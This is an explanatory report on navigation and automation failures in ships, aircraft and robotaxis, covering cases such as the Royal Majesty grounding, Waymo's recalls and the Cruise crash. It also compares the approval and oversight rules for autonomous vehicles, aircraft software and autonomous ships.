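The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had about 34 hours to find a navigation fault, compared with minutes for the 737 crews, but they didn't find it. Soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. It gave a brief chirping alarm and showed "DR" on a small screen. The autopilot wasn't designed to check for this change, so it steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

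Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current, so the ship drifted off course at about half a knot, too slowly for anyone on the bridge to notice. After 34 hours it was 17 nautical miles off course. It ran aground near Nantucket with more than 1,500 people aboard, none of whom were hurt.

The autopilot checked the satellite position against its own dead reckoning. With the antenna disconnected, both positions came from the same compass and speed measurements, so they always agreed. The officers' regular position plots didn't reveal the error either, because they took the positions from the same receiver. The NTSB noted in its 1997 report that another radio-navigation set on the bridge, which used Loran-C, would have shown the error.

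There were also cues outside the ship. On the last evening, the chief officer mistook a buoy on radar for the one he expected, which was elsewhere. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts then reported lights that should not have been there and, later, blue and white water ahead. The officers explained away each cue because the display showed the ship exactly on its route. Extra time helps only if people use it to look for evidence that doesn't come from the faulty system.

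### Jammed and falsified positions

A loose cable can cut off a satellite signal by accident, but people can also interfere with the signal deliberately. Jamming drowns out the signal with radio noise, so the receiver usually cannot determine its position and can raise an alarm. Spoofing sends imitation signals that produce a plausible but wrong position, which an autopilot may follow without warning the crew.

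Spoofing can also corrupt an aircraft's backup navigation. Airliners carry an inertial system that tracks movement without any outside signal, but on some aircraft the software corrects the inertial position with satellite data, so a false satellite position can make both wrong. In 2023, the crew of a business jet bound for Dubai lost reliable navigation in this way and nearly entered Iranian airspace without permission, according to crew reports collected by OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners. An air traffic controller guided them by radar instead. OPSGROUP estimated that the number of flights spoofed each day rose from about 300 in January 2024 to about 1,500 in August. Crews also reported false warnings to pull up from terrain while cruising at high altitude. Crews that learn to dismiss these warnings may also dismiss a real one.

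Showing that interference caused a particular accident is much harder. On 17 June 2025, the oil tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman during a period of heavy interference. Two days earlier, Front Eagle's tracking signal had placed it on land in Iran. But the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates, citing preliminary information, blamed a navigational misjudgement aboard one of the ships. A false position on a public tracking map doesn't prove that the officers were relying on it, since they also had radar and could keep watch by eye. Investigators would need the ships' voyage recorders to tell whether an autopilot was following a false position when the ships collided.

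### HMNZS Manawanui

HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship, was surveying a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 when its crew tried to turn away from land. The ship didn't respond, because the autopilot was still on and holding the old heading. A naval court of inquiry found that the crew mistook this for a failure of the thrusters that steer and drive the ship. The ship ran onto the reef, caught fire and sank the next day. All 75 people aboard survived.

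The autopilot did what its settings required and had no false reading, but the crew were wrong about what those settings were. A panel on the bridge showed whether the autopilot was on, but someone had to think to look at it. The crew were less likely to do so because they believed a thruster had failed, and people who believe that look for a way to restore the thruster. A more prominent autopilot light might have saved the ship that evening, but it would not have fixed the shortcomings the court also found in training, planning and supervision.

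### The shared sequence

In most of these cases, software received or produced a false input and acted on it with full authority. The people responsible got a weak or misleading cue and responded too late or in the wrong way. Only the Waymo software was an AI agent.

| Case | Kind of software | What was false | Cue to people | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Learned | Prediction that the car was in the bus's way | Nobody aboard; citations and videos afterwards | Software update about two months after the first known event |
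| Waymo, 12 January 2026 | Learned, with remote assistance | The assistant's "No" | A yes-or-no question | None before the car passed the bus |
| 737 MAX | Fixed logic | One angle-of-attack sensor | Several warnings at once, none naming MCAS | Too small on one flight, too late on the other |
| Royal Majesty | Fixed logic | Position estimated without satellites | A brief alarm and two letters on a screen | None until the ship ran aground |
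| Manawanui | Fixed logic | The crew's belief that they were steering by hand | An autopilot panel they did not check | Treated as a thruster failure |

The lessons about people from cases involving fixed logic apply to AI agents with little change, because an operator faces the same problem whether a rule or a trained model produced the wrong command. In laboratory experiments on supervision, people who were watching also sometimes failed to act. But the investigations show that a wrong explanation can be worse than inattention. The Royal Majesty's officers and the Manawanui's crew were busy throughout, and each explanation they accepted made the next cue easier to dismiss.

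Methods for finding the fault carry over less well from MCAS to learned systems. An engineer who read the design of MCAS before the first crash could have seen that it relied on one sensor and could act without limit. Reading a single rule would not have revealed the Waymo fault, because a feature that had worked acceptably for some time began to fail when the predictions it relied on changed. Developers of learned systems therefore have to repeat old tests after each update, even for features they have not touched. A stopped school bus is easy to simulate, and a test in which the car must stay put until the stop arm folds away has a clear pass or fail result.

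Independent evidence helps catch false readings with both kinds of software. If the level sensor in the waterworks tank sticks at 3 metres, the control-room screen and the plant's stored records will both show 3 metres, because both come from that sensor. But if the flow meters show 200 cubic metres an hour going in and 100 coming out, the level should have risen by a metre in the past hour. A few lines of fixed logic could compare the level with the flows every minute and sound an alarm that shows the operator which reading to doubt.

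## Investigated cases in which a fallback did harm or one fault hit many units

Fallbacks also depend on sensor readings, and a false reading can cause an injury during a routine roadside stop. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car dragged a pedestrian about six metres while pulling over. A fallback that works for one car can also cause problems when hundreds of cars use it on the same evening.

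### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then moved off with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to examine the crash, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, so it headed for the kerb and reached 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped only when the software detected a problem with how the wheels were turning.

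Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in a live lane. But this fallback relied on the same software that had just lost track of the pedestrian. One of the car's cameras still captured her legs, but the software did not detect a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

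Firefighters had to free the woman, who survived with serious injuries. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, such a crash could cause a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet driving five million miles, roughly Cruise's driverless total at the time, would have a 61% chance of causing no such injury.

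California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said one reason was that the company had not initially disclosed the dragging. According to a California State Assembly background paper, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Cars that stop together

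The Cruise car would have done less harm by staying where it was, but stationary cars caused the trouble in the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars first asked remote staff for confirmation, and the queue of requests described earlier kept them waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

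Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment. A trial with 50 cars would probably have shown no problem, because a few assistants could have answered every request within seconds. To reduce the queue of requests, Waymo gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This change removes a human check from some crossings, so Waymo has to show that the cars judge those junctions well without it.

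The malfunction that stopped at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars in Wuhan in March 2026 interrupted service for about four months. There appears to be no public account of which part failed, so the remedy is hard to judge. If the cars lost contact with a central server, they would need a way to reach the roadside without it, but if they all received a faulty update, Baidu would need to change how it releases software.

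Stopped cars can also block fire engines and ambulances. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the top US car-safety official said in July 2026 there was a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. California's 2026 rules let authorities declare an emergency zone that driverless cars must leave and stay out of (Automotive Fleet). But a car stopped by a malfunction may be unable to leave, so emergency crews still need a quick way to move it by hand.

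### Flooded roads and smoke

Two of the 2026 recalls each followed an incident with a single car. On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to Dent (2026) in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

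Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), shows that Waymo tightened the fleet's operating limits on the day of the incident. Weather-related controls and map changes kept cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, so NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required it to amend the filing.

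The temporary limits did not end the problem. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April limits applied to faster roads, so they may not have covered the streets that flooded. Limits based on weather also depend on the company knowing where water will collect, and a blocked drain can flood a street that was not forecast to flood.

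The software in Amazon's Zoox robotaxis could fail to detect smoke at all. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by thick smoke and had not been marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The company recalled all 105 of its vehicles and sent them new software on 15 July.

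The affected software had been in use since 23 April, so the fleet had one such event in 58 days. At the same rate per car, a fleet of 4,000 would have had about 38. One event is far too few for a reliable estimate, but a fault that seems rare in a small fleet can occur every week in a large one. Fires and road accidents are also common in any city. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* describes a letter in which NHTSA's administrator rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

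### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways on 12 November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director noted at the time that construction and police activity can differ on freeways. The company therefore knew about the hazard before the service began, but its cars still mishandled it.

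NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events involving Waymo cars in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on, a clear example of a common-cause failure. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

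Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to issue a recall, which covered 3,871 cars. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements without giving details. By 2 July, Waymo had told the regulator that all its driverless cars had received the new software between 16 and 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed a car that might already be inside one.

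According to the filing, Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, whereas Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives the date as July. Waymo may have first sent the cars out without fare-paying passengers, which would explain the difference.

The correction didn't prevent further incidents. Three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

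A DMV spokesman explained the ban by saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). According to CBS News, the DMV also stressed that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

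Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, and The Straits Times reported the next day that the company was still working on a remedy. The only detailed count of the autumn incidents comes from a weaker source, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarizes the filing. It reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, three more on 9 November, and a recall of 4,488 vehicles. If the dates are right, an earlier suspension could have prevented the last three incidents. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving within a day.

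According to Waymo, none of the autumn incidents caused a collision or injury. But 11 harmless incidents are too few to show that the danger is small. Even if each had an independent 24% chance of causing an injury, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 11 did. Road workers on foot also have little protection from a car at freeway speed. These risks could justify the DMV's action even though Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. Koopman, in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), welcomed the ban as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

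The ban also forces longer trips onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians, or may lead passengers to choose a human driver instead. The DMV would need crash rates for those alternatives to know how much risk the ban removes overall. It can be more confident that the ban protects freeway workers, who have no say in whether a robotaxi drives past them.

### A flight plan that stopped two computers

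Fixed control logic can have common-cause failures too. On 28 August 2023, a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris shut down both the main and backup computers that process flight plans for NATS in Britain. The plan contained two waypoints called DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in France. When the software looked for the section of the route in British airspace, it matched the wrong DVL and could not find a valid section.

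Engineers had designed the software to stop if it couldn't process a plan safely, so that it would not pass bad data to air traffic controllers. When the main computer stopped, the backup took over and received the same plan. It ran the same software, so it stopped too. Both failed within about 20 seconds.

A backup that runs the same program as the primary protects against a broken power supply or a failed disk, but not against an input that the program can't handle. This is the simplest case of the earlier calculation of how a shared cause defeats two channels, because the second channel was certain to fail on this input.

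Controllers could still keep aircraft apart, and the system already held about four hours of flight data. After that, staff would have had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of several hundred. NATS therefore limited the number of flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Engineers took about six hours to restore the system. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority found that more than four hours passed before they asked the software's manufacturer for help.

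The system had processed about 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this failure. By the 3/r rule, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below one in five million plans. At about three million plans a year, such a shutdown could still happen as often as once every 20 months.

NATS gave its staff a procedure for removing a problem plan and had the software corrected. A more general remedy would be to set aside any plan the software can't process, send it to a person and continue with the next. Similarly, if a waterworks controller receives an impossible reading from one sensor, it may be safer to reject the reading and keep supplying water than to shut down the plant, provided an independent measurement is available.

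### The Airbus A320 correction

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where several people needed hospital treatment. Airbus identified a possible malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the movable surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. On 28 November, it warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in these computers and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft might need a correction.

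EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to correct each affected aircraft before its next flight, but could first make up to three flights without passengers to get it to a place where mechanics could do the work. For most aircraft, this meant reloading an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Some older aircraft needed different hardware. Airbus said that by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the correction.

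The two aviation faults differ in how many units they are likely to affect at the same time. Any computer running the NATS software would have stopped on receiving that flight plan, so identical backups could not have helped. Radiation corrupts data at random, so even if thousands of A320s share the weakness, only one might be affected on a given day. A strong solar storm, however, would raise the risk for every aircraft in the air at once.

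### Why one update can help or harm a whole fleet

Mechanics corrected almost all the affected A320s in about three days, even though they had to load software into each aircraft individually. Waymo spent four weeks working on new software and then two weeks updating its 3,871 cars wirelessly. The A320 fix was faster mostly because Airbus could return to a version that had already flown for years, whereas Waymo had to write new software and check that it did not create other problems.

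Waymo's other updates have varied in speed. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a correction for cars that hit chains and gates. Waymo released it in November 2024, and all 1,212 affected cars had it by late December. According to AutoSpies, a correction for cars that lose sight of an officer directing traffic took from mid-September to early November 2026, and the crash that led to that recall had happened on 8 May.

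A slow release can be deliberate. Suppose, with an invented failure rate, that an update introduces a fault that causes one dangerous event every 100,000 miles. Waymo's fleet of February 2026 drove about four million miles a week, so it would have 40 such events in the first week if every car received the update at once. If only 5% of the cars received it, the company would expect two. The chance of seeing no events in those cars, and so missing the fault, would be

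e^(−2) = 0.14

after one week and e^(−4), or about 2%, after two.

If the update instead corrects an existing fault with the same rate, keeping it from 95% of the fleet for two weeks allows 76 dangerous events that an immediate release would have prevented. The company doesn't know in advance how many new faults an update contains, so it can't tell whether a delay will prevent more dangerous events than it allows.

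A company can avoid much of this dilemma by changing the operating limits. When Waymo kept its cars away from roads that might flood, it reduced the danger the same day and gained time to test new software. Lost service is usually easier to accept than an untested change to how the cars drive. But a company has to know which condition to avoid, and Waymo could keep its cars off freeways but hardly off every street that a school bus might use.

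A staged release can also reveal only the faults that the first cars encounter. Two weeks without problems in dry Phoenix would be little evidence of how an update handles floods in Texas. Developers can partly address this by choosing the first cars from different cities. As the school-bus recall showed, they also need to repeat old tests before any car gets the update.

### Testing and reversing changes in each sector

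The table describes typical practice, which varies between companies and countries.

| Sector | How a change reaches each unit | Usual check before use | How staff can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Wirelessly, often over days or weeks | The company's own simulations and road tests | Restore earlier software, or tighten operating limits at once |
| Aircraft | Mechanics load it on the ground | Tests by the manufacturer, and approval under aviation rules | Reload an approved earlier version |
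| Air traffic systems | Engineers install it at a control centre | Trials on a separate copy, under a regulator's oversight | Restore earlier software and limit traffic meanwhile |
| Ships | Technicians install it ship by ship, or over a satellite link | Supplier's tests, and a classification society's review for important systems | Restore earlier software while the crew steers by hand |
| Water plants | Engineers install it plant by plant | Tests on a spare controller or a simulator, where the utility has one | Restore a saved program and run equipment by hand |

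Robotaxi companies can release a software fix without first getting a regulator's approval. In California, a company must apply to the DMV to change the operating limits in its permit, which gives the state some control over where new software is used. Aviation's slower approval process catches some mistakes before they reach passengers, but a weakness still got through in the A320 case.

Differences between water plants limit how far one mistake can spread. An engineer who enters the wrong pump rule at one plant doesn't affect the next town, whose pumps and tanks need different settings. Mistakes can spread further if many utilities buy the same controller and let its supplier update them all remotely. The supplier could then repair a hundred plants in a night, or give all of them the same wrong chlorine dose. The fixed cap on dosing described earlier would limit that dose, but only if the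 supplier's update can't change the cap too.

Going back to an earlier version also restores its faults. A learned controller that keeps training in service, such as RLTune, may have no single earlier version to restore, because each plant's copy has learned from different data. A utility would need to save the controller's parameters regularly and test the saved copy against current conditions. A controller that worked well in March may no longer be safe to restore in June if the plant has replaced a pump in between.

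## Approval and oversight rules for road vehicles, aircraft and ships

A company in the United States can put driverless cars on the road without federal approval of their software. Aircraft manufacturers must satisfy an aviation authority before their aircraft can carry passengers. An international code now covers autonomous cargo ships, but no country has to apply it.

The rules for road vehicles, aircraft and ships differ in who approves a system before use, what the applicant must show, who is accountable while the system runs, what a software change triggers, and who can stop the system.

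### American federal law

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the national safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards by testing some models and investigating possible defects. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether software can drive. A robotaxi based on an ordinary car therefore needs no special federal permission. One without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's, has needed an exemption from the standards written for vehicles with human drivers.

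A company that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it first has to investigate and hear the company's objections. In the school-bus case, Waymo filed its recall nearly eight weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation, and the cars kept driving in the meantime. A software update needs no federal approval, but if it repairs a safety defect, the company has to file a recall, even when every car already has the new version.

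State law decides who is responsible for a traffic offence. Texas has treated the owner of the driving system as the car's operator, so Austin could ticket Waymo. Someone injured by a driverless car can sue the company for negligence or for supplying a defective product, much as they could after any other crash.

### California's permits

California requires an approval step that federal law lacks. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. Under the rules of 28 April 2026, each test phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules also set stricter requirements for a company's safety case, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New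 AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission.

A 50,000-mile test phase can reveal that a car drives very badly, but it can't show that the car is as safe as a human driver. In the IIHS comparison, human drivers had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would have a 13% chance (e^(−2.03)) of finishing the phase without a crash. Waymo's California fleet covers that distance in less than four hours. The safety case and the DMV's powers after it issues a permit therefore matter more than the test mileage.

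The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the department can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather in which its cars drive. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways six days after three of its cars entered a closed construction area in November 2026. Companies must also report their mileage, system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. If the DMV publishes these figures, outsiders could calculate crash rates in California for companies such as Zoox.

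Until July 2026, California police could not ticket a driverless car they had stopped, because there was no driver to cite. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, describes how officers in San Bruno could not cite Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance, which starts a review by the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. This partly addresses the complaint from Austin's school police that Waymo paid its tickets but its cars kept repeating the offence.

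The rules also require companies to respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, and Jacobs reports that they have two minutes to move cars out of a designated emergency area. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, describes a further penalty when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The two-minute duty probably matters more, because a fire can destroy a house in less than 30 minutes.

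The final rules for remote staff are looser than the first draft. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the DMV had proposed a dedicated permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants, but now requires one only for remote drivers. Assistants still need training and a driving licence. Because the permit depends on who steers rather than who can cause harm, it would not be required for an assistant like the one in Austin, who gave the wrong answer about the school bus without touching the controls.

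The California DMV's rules allow driverless heavy trucks on the state's roads for the first time. This could still change, because the Teamsters union has sued the DMV over it (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*).

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires national approval before a car may legally drive itself. The government must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act's safety standard requires such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

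It also makes a company, the authorized self-driving entity, responsible for keeping each authorized vehicle safe and within the law. A person in the driving seat is not guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives itself, but must take over after a valid request to do so. If there is no such person, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator is responsible for oversight. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

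A company can commit a crime under the Act if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information. British authorities can also suspend or withdraw an authorization. In the Cruise case, California's regulator had to rely on its permit powers.

Most of this system still depends on detailed regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to have it fully working in the second half of 2027 and to run a permit scheme for small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

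### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel instruments on 24 June 2026. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules. It uses type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before sale and other countries that apply the regulation accept the result. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, suits countries with self-certification. It takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). American support for the text therefore has no effect on American roads by itself.

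UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the expected date for the rules to enter into force as about a month after the vote. But the treaty behind UN Regulations normally gives countries six months to object, so Regulation 185 would enter into force around January 2027. Each country's traffic law still determines whether a car may use the road without a driver.

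To get approval, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the software's whole life. It must also show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After sale, it must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on such evidence than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This avoids the problem of companies training their software to pass a known test, but leaves more to each authority's judgement. Under type approval, the authority must also decide whether a later software change needs a new or extended approval.

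Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft's standard is the performance of a competent and careful human driver. Waymo's published comparison uses average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A fleet could beat that average and still drive worse than a careful person, and there is no official crash rate for careful drivers.

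The framework does not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so it leaves out the kind of supervision that the Volvo experiments tested.

### How authorities certify aircraft

Aviation authorities require stronger evidence of safety where a failure would be worse. For a large airliner, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a hazardous failure and once in 100,000 for a major one. The applicant therefore has to rate how severe each failure would be before deciding how much evidence to produce.

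A wrong hazard rating can undermine the later steps of a safety assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", partly because it misjudged how pilots would respond. That rating allowed the design to depend on one sensor.

Since nobody can test software for a billion hours, authorities look at how engineers wrote it. Engineers must trace each requirement to particular lines of code and each line back to a requirement, and test both. The more severe a possible failure is, the more thorough this work must be. In the revised MCAS, for example, an engineer can point to the lines that shut the system off when the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and test them at 5.4 and 5.6.

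A learned model fits this method badly. Suppose a model examines a camera picture and decides whether a runway lies ahead. Each of its units calculates

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x values come from the picture or from earlier units, and training has set the weights w and the constant b. The code that does this may be a short loop of multiplication and addition. One picture can make every line run, so the usual measure of test coverage reaches 100% without showing what the model will do with the next picture.

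The model's behaviour comes from its weights, which may number in the millions, and no engineer can say which of them meets the requirement "recognize a runway in rain". Deleting one weight may leave the model's answers unchanged on a thousand test pictures but change its answer on the next. Line-by-line checks can show that the code multiplies correctly, but not that the model learned to recognize runways rather than, for example, the approach lights that appeared in most of its training pictures.

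### Europe's proposals and the FAA's approach

EASA wants to fill this gap with evidence about the data and the training. An applicant would explain how it chose and labelled the data, show that they represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and test the model on unfamiliar and disturbed inputs. The evidence should also cover monitoring in service, because a model can become less accurate when operating conditions change. This kind of evidence differs from tracing a requirement to a line of code, and it is weaker for rare conditions because the data contain few examples of them.

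EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU AI Act. EASA intends the framework to be usable in further aviation domains later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to connect these general specifications to domain-specific rules. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work includes the first proposal but not the second. The third concept paper is guidance and is still in draft. None of these documents yet gives a manufacturer a complete, settled route to approval for a learned system with full authority.

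EASA also wants the amount of evidence required for an AI tool to depend on how much people rely on its output. If another method fully and independently checks that output, the tool may need no separate qualification. For example, a model that marks possible cracks in photographs of an engine could be exempt if an inspector examined every part anyway. If the inspector examined only the parts the model had marked, the airline would be relying on the model, and the exemption would no longer be justified.

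The 2024 roadmap from the FAA, the American aviation authority, separates learned AI, whose training has stopped, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A fixed model can be assured before release, like other software, while a changing one would also need assurance during operation. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses, expand in steps, and work within existing rules where it can. For a novel design, it can set special conditions for that aircraft. This may let the FAA learn more from real projects than EASA does before it writes a general rule, but other manufacturers can't know in advance what it will require.

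A design change to a certified aircraft, including new software, needs approval, and the more the change affects safety, the stricter the approval process. If a danger appears in service, the authority can ground aircraft at once, as EASA did with the uncorrected A320s.

### The pilot, and drones without one in sight

Under international rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the operation of an aircraft, whether or not that pilot is handling the controls. On international flights, the airline generally has to pay any compensation. Autoland makes the rule about the pilot hard to apply, because the pilot may be unconscious while the software chooses the runway. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants to state who remains responsible under advanced automation, which indicates that there is no general answer yet.

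Drone rules already move some responsibility from a pilot to a company. In the European Union, an operator usually needs authorization from the national authority to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. The operator submits an assessment of the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and riskier flights require stronger evidence. The most dangerous operations, such as carrying passengers, need certification much like that for ordinary aircraft.

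American drone operators have relied on waivers and exemptions from rules written for pilots who can see their drones. In August 2025 the FAA proposed standard rules instead. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the agency accepts, a process closer to the certification of cars than of airliners. Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators would oversee individual flights and intervene where the system allowed it. This arrangement suits one person overseeing many drones, but the company has to give that person enough time and information to act.

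### The IMO code for autonomous ships

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. It covers cargo ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives a minimum size of 500 gross tonnage, but IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships where practicable. The code can also apply to crewed ships. If software steers while engineers on board look after the machinery, the provisions apply to the steering.

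The flag state, the country that registers the ship, handles approval or delegates the surveys and certificates to a recognized organization. The owner or builder first describes the intended operation in a document called the concept of operations. The authorities then review the preliminary design, assess simulations and tests, and decide on final approval. During sea trials, the ship can operate under a provisional certificate limited to a stated area and period. The applicant must show the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but the code doesn't define that level with an accident rate.

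Shipowners can choose which country's flag to fly, so some may look for a lenient country. Under the code, a ship's certificate ends when the ship changes flag, and the new country should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. This limits the problem only if the new country applies the code.

A software update that may affect compatibility, security or stability calls for another survey. If a change alters the concept of operations, the owner should also repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. This is stricter than American federal law on cars. However, whether an update is surveyed depends on who decides that it "may affect" stability, and they may not foresee its effects. For example, Waymo's engineers presumably didn't expect their August 2025 update to change how the cars behaved around school buses.

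### A master who is not aboard

Every ship under the code has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time and each has enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

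The master must approve the voyage plan and any change to it before the navigation system can use it. The system may still choose individual manoeuvres to avoid collisions. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls, so that a frozen navigation computer can't block the command to take over from it.

The definition of a ship's master in British law does not require the master to be on board. *MGN 703*, a British guidance note on remotely operated vessels, cites a 1995 law that defines a master as anyone, except a pilot, who has "command or charge of a ship". The note makes the owner or operator responsible for ensuring that remote watchkeepers are qualified.

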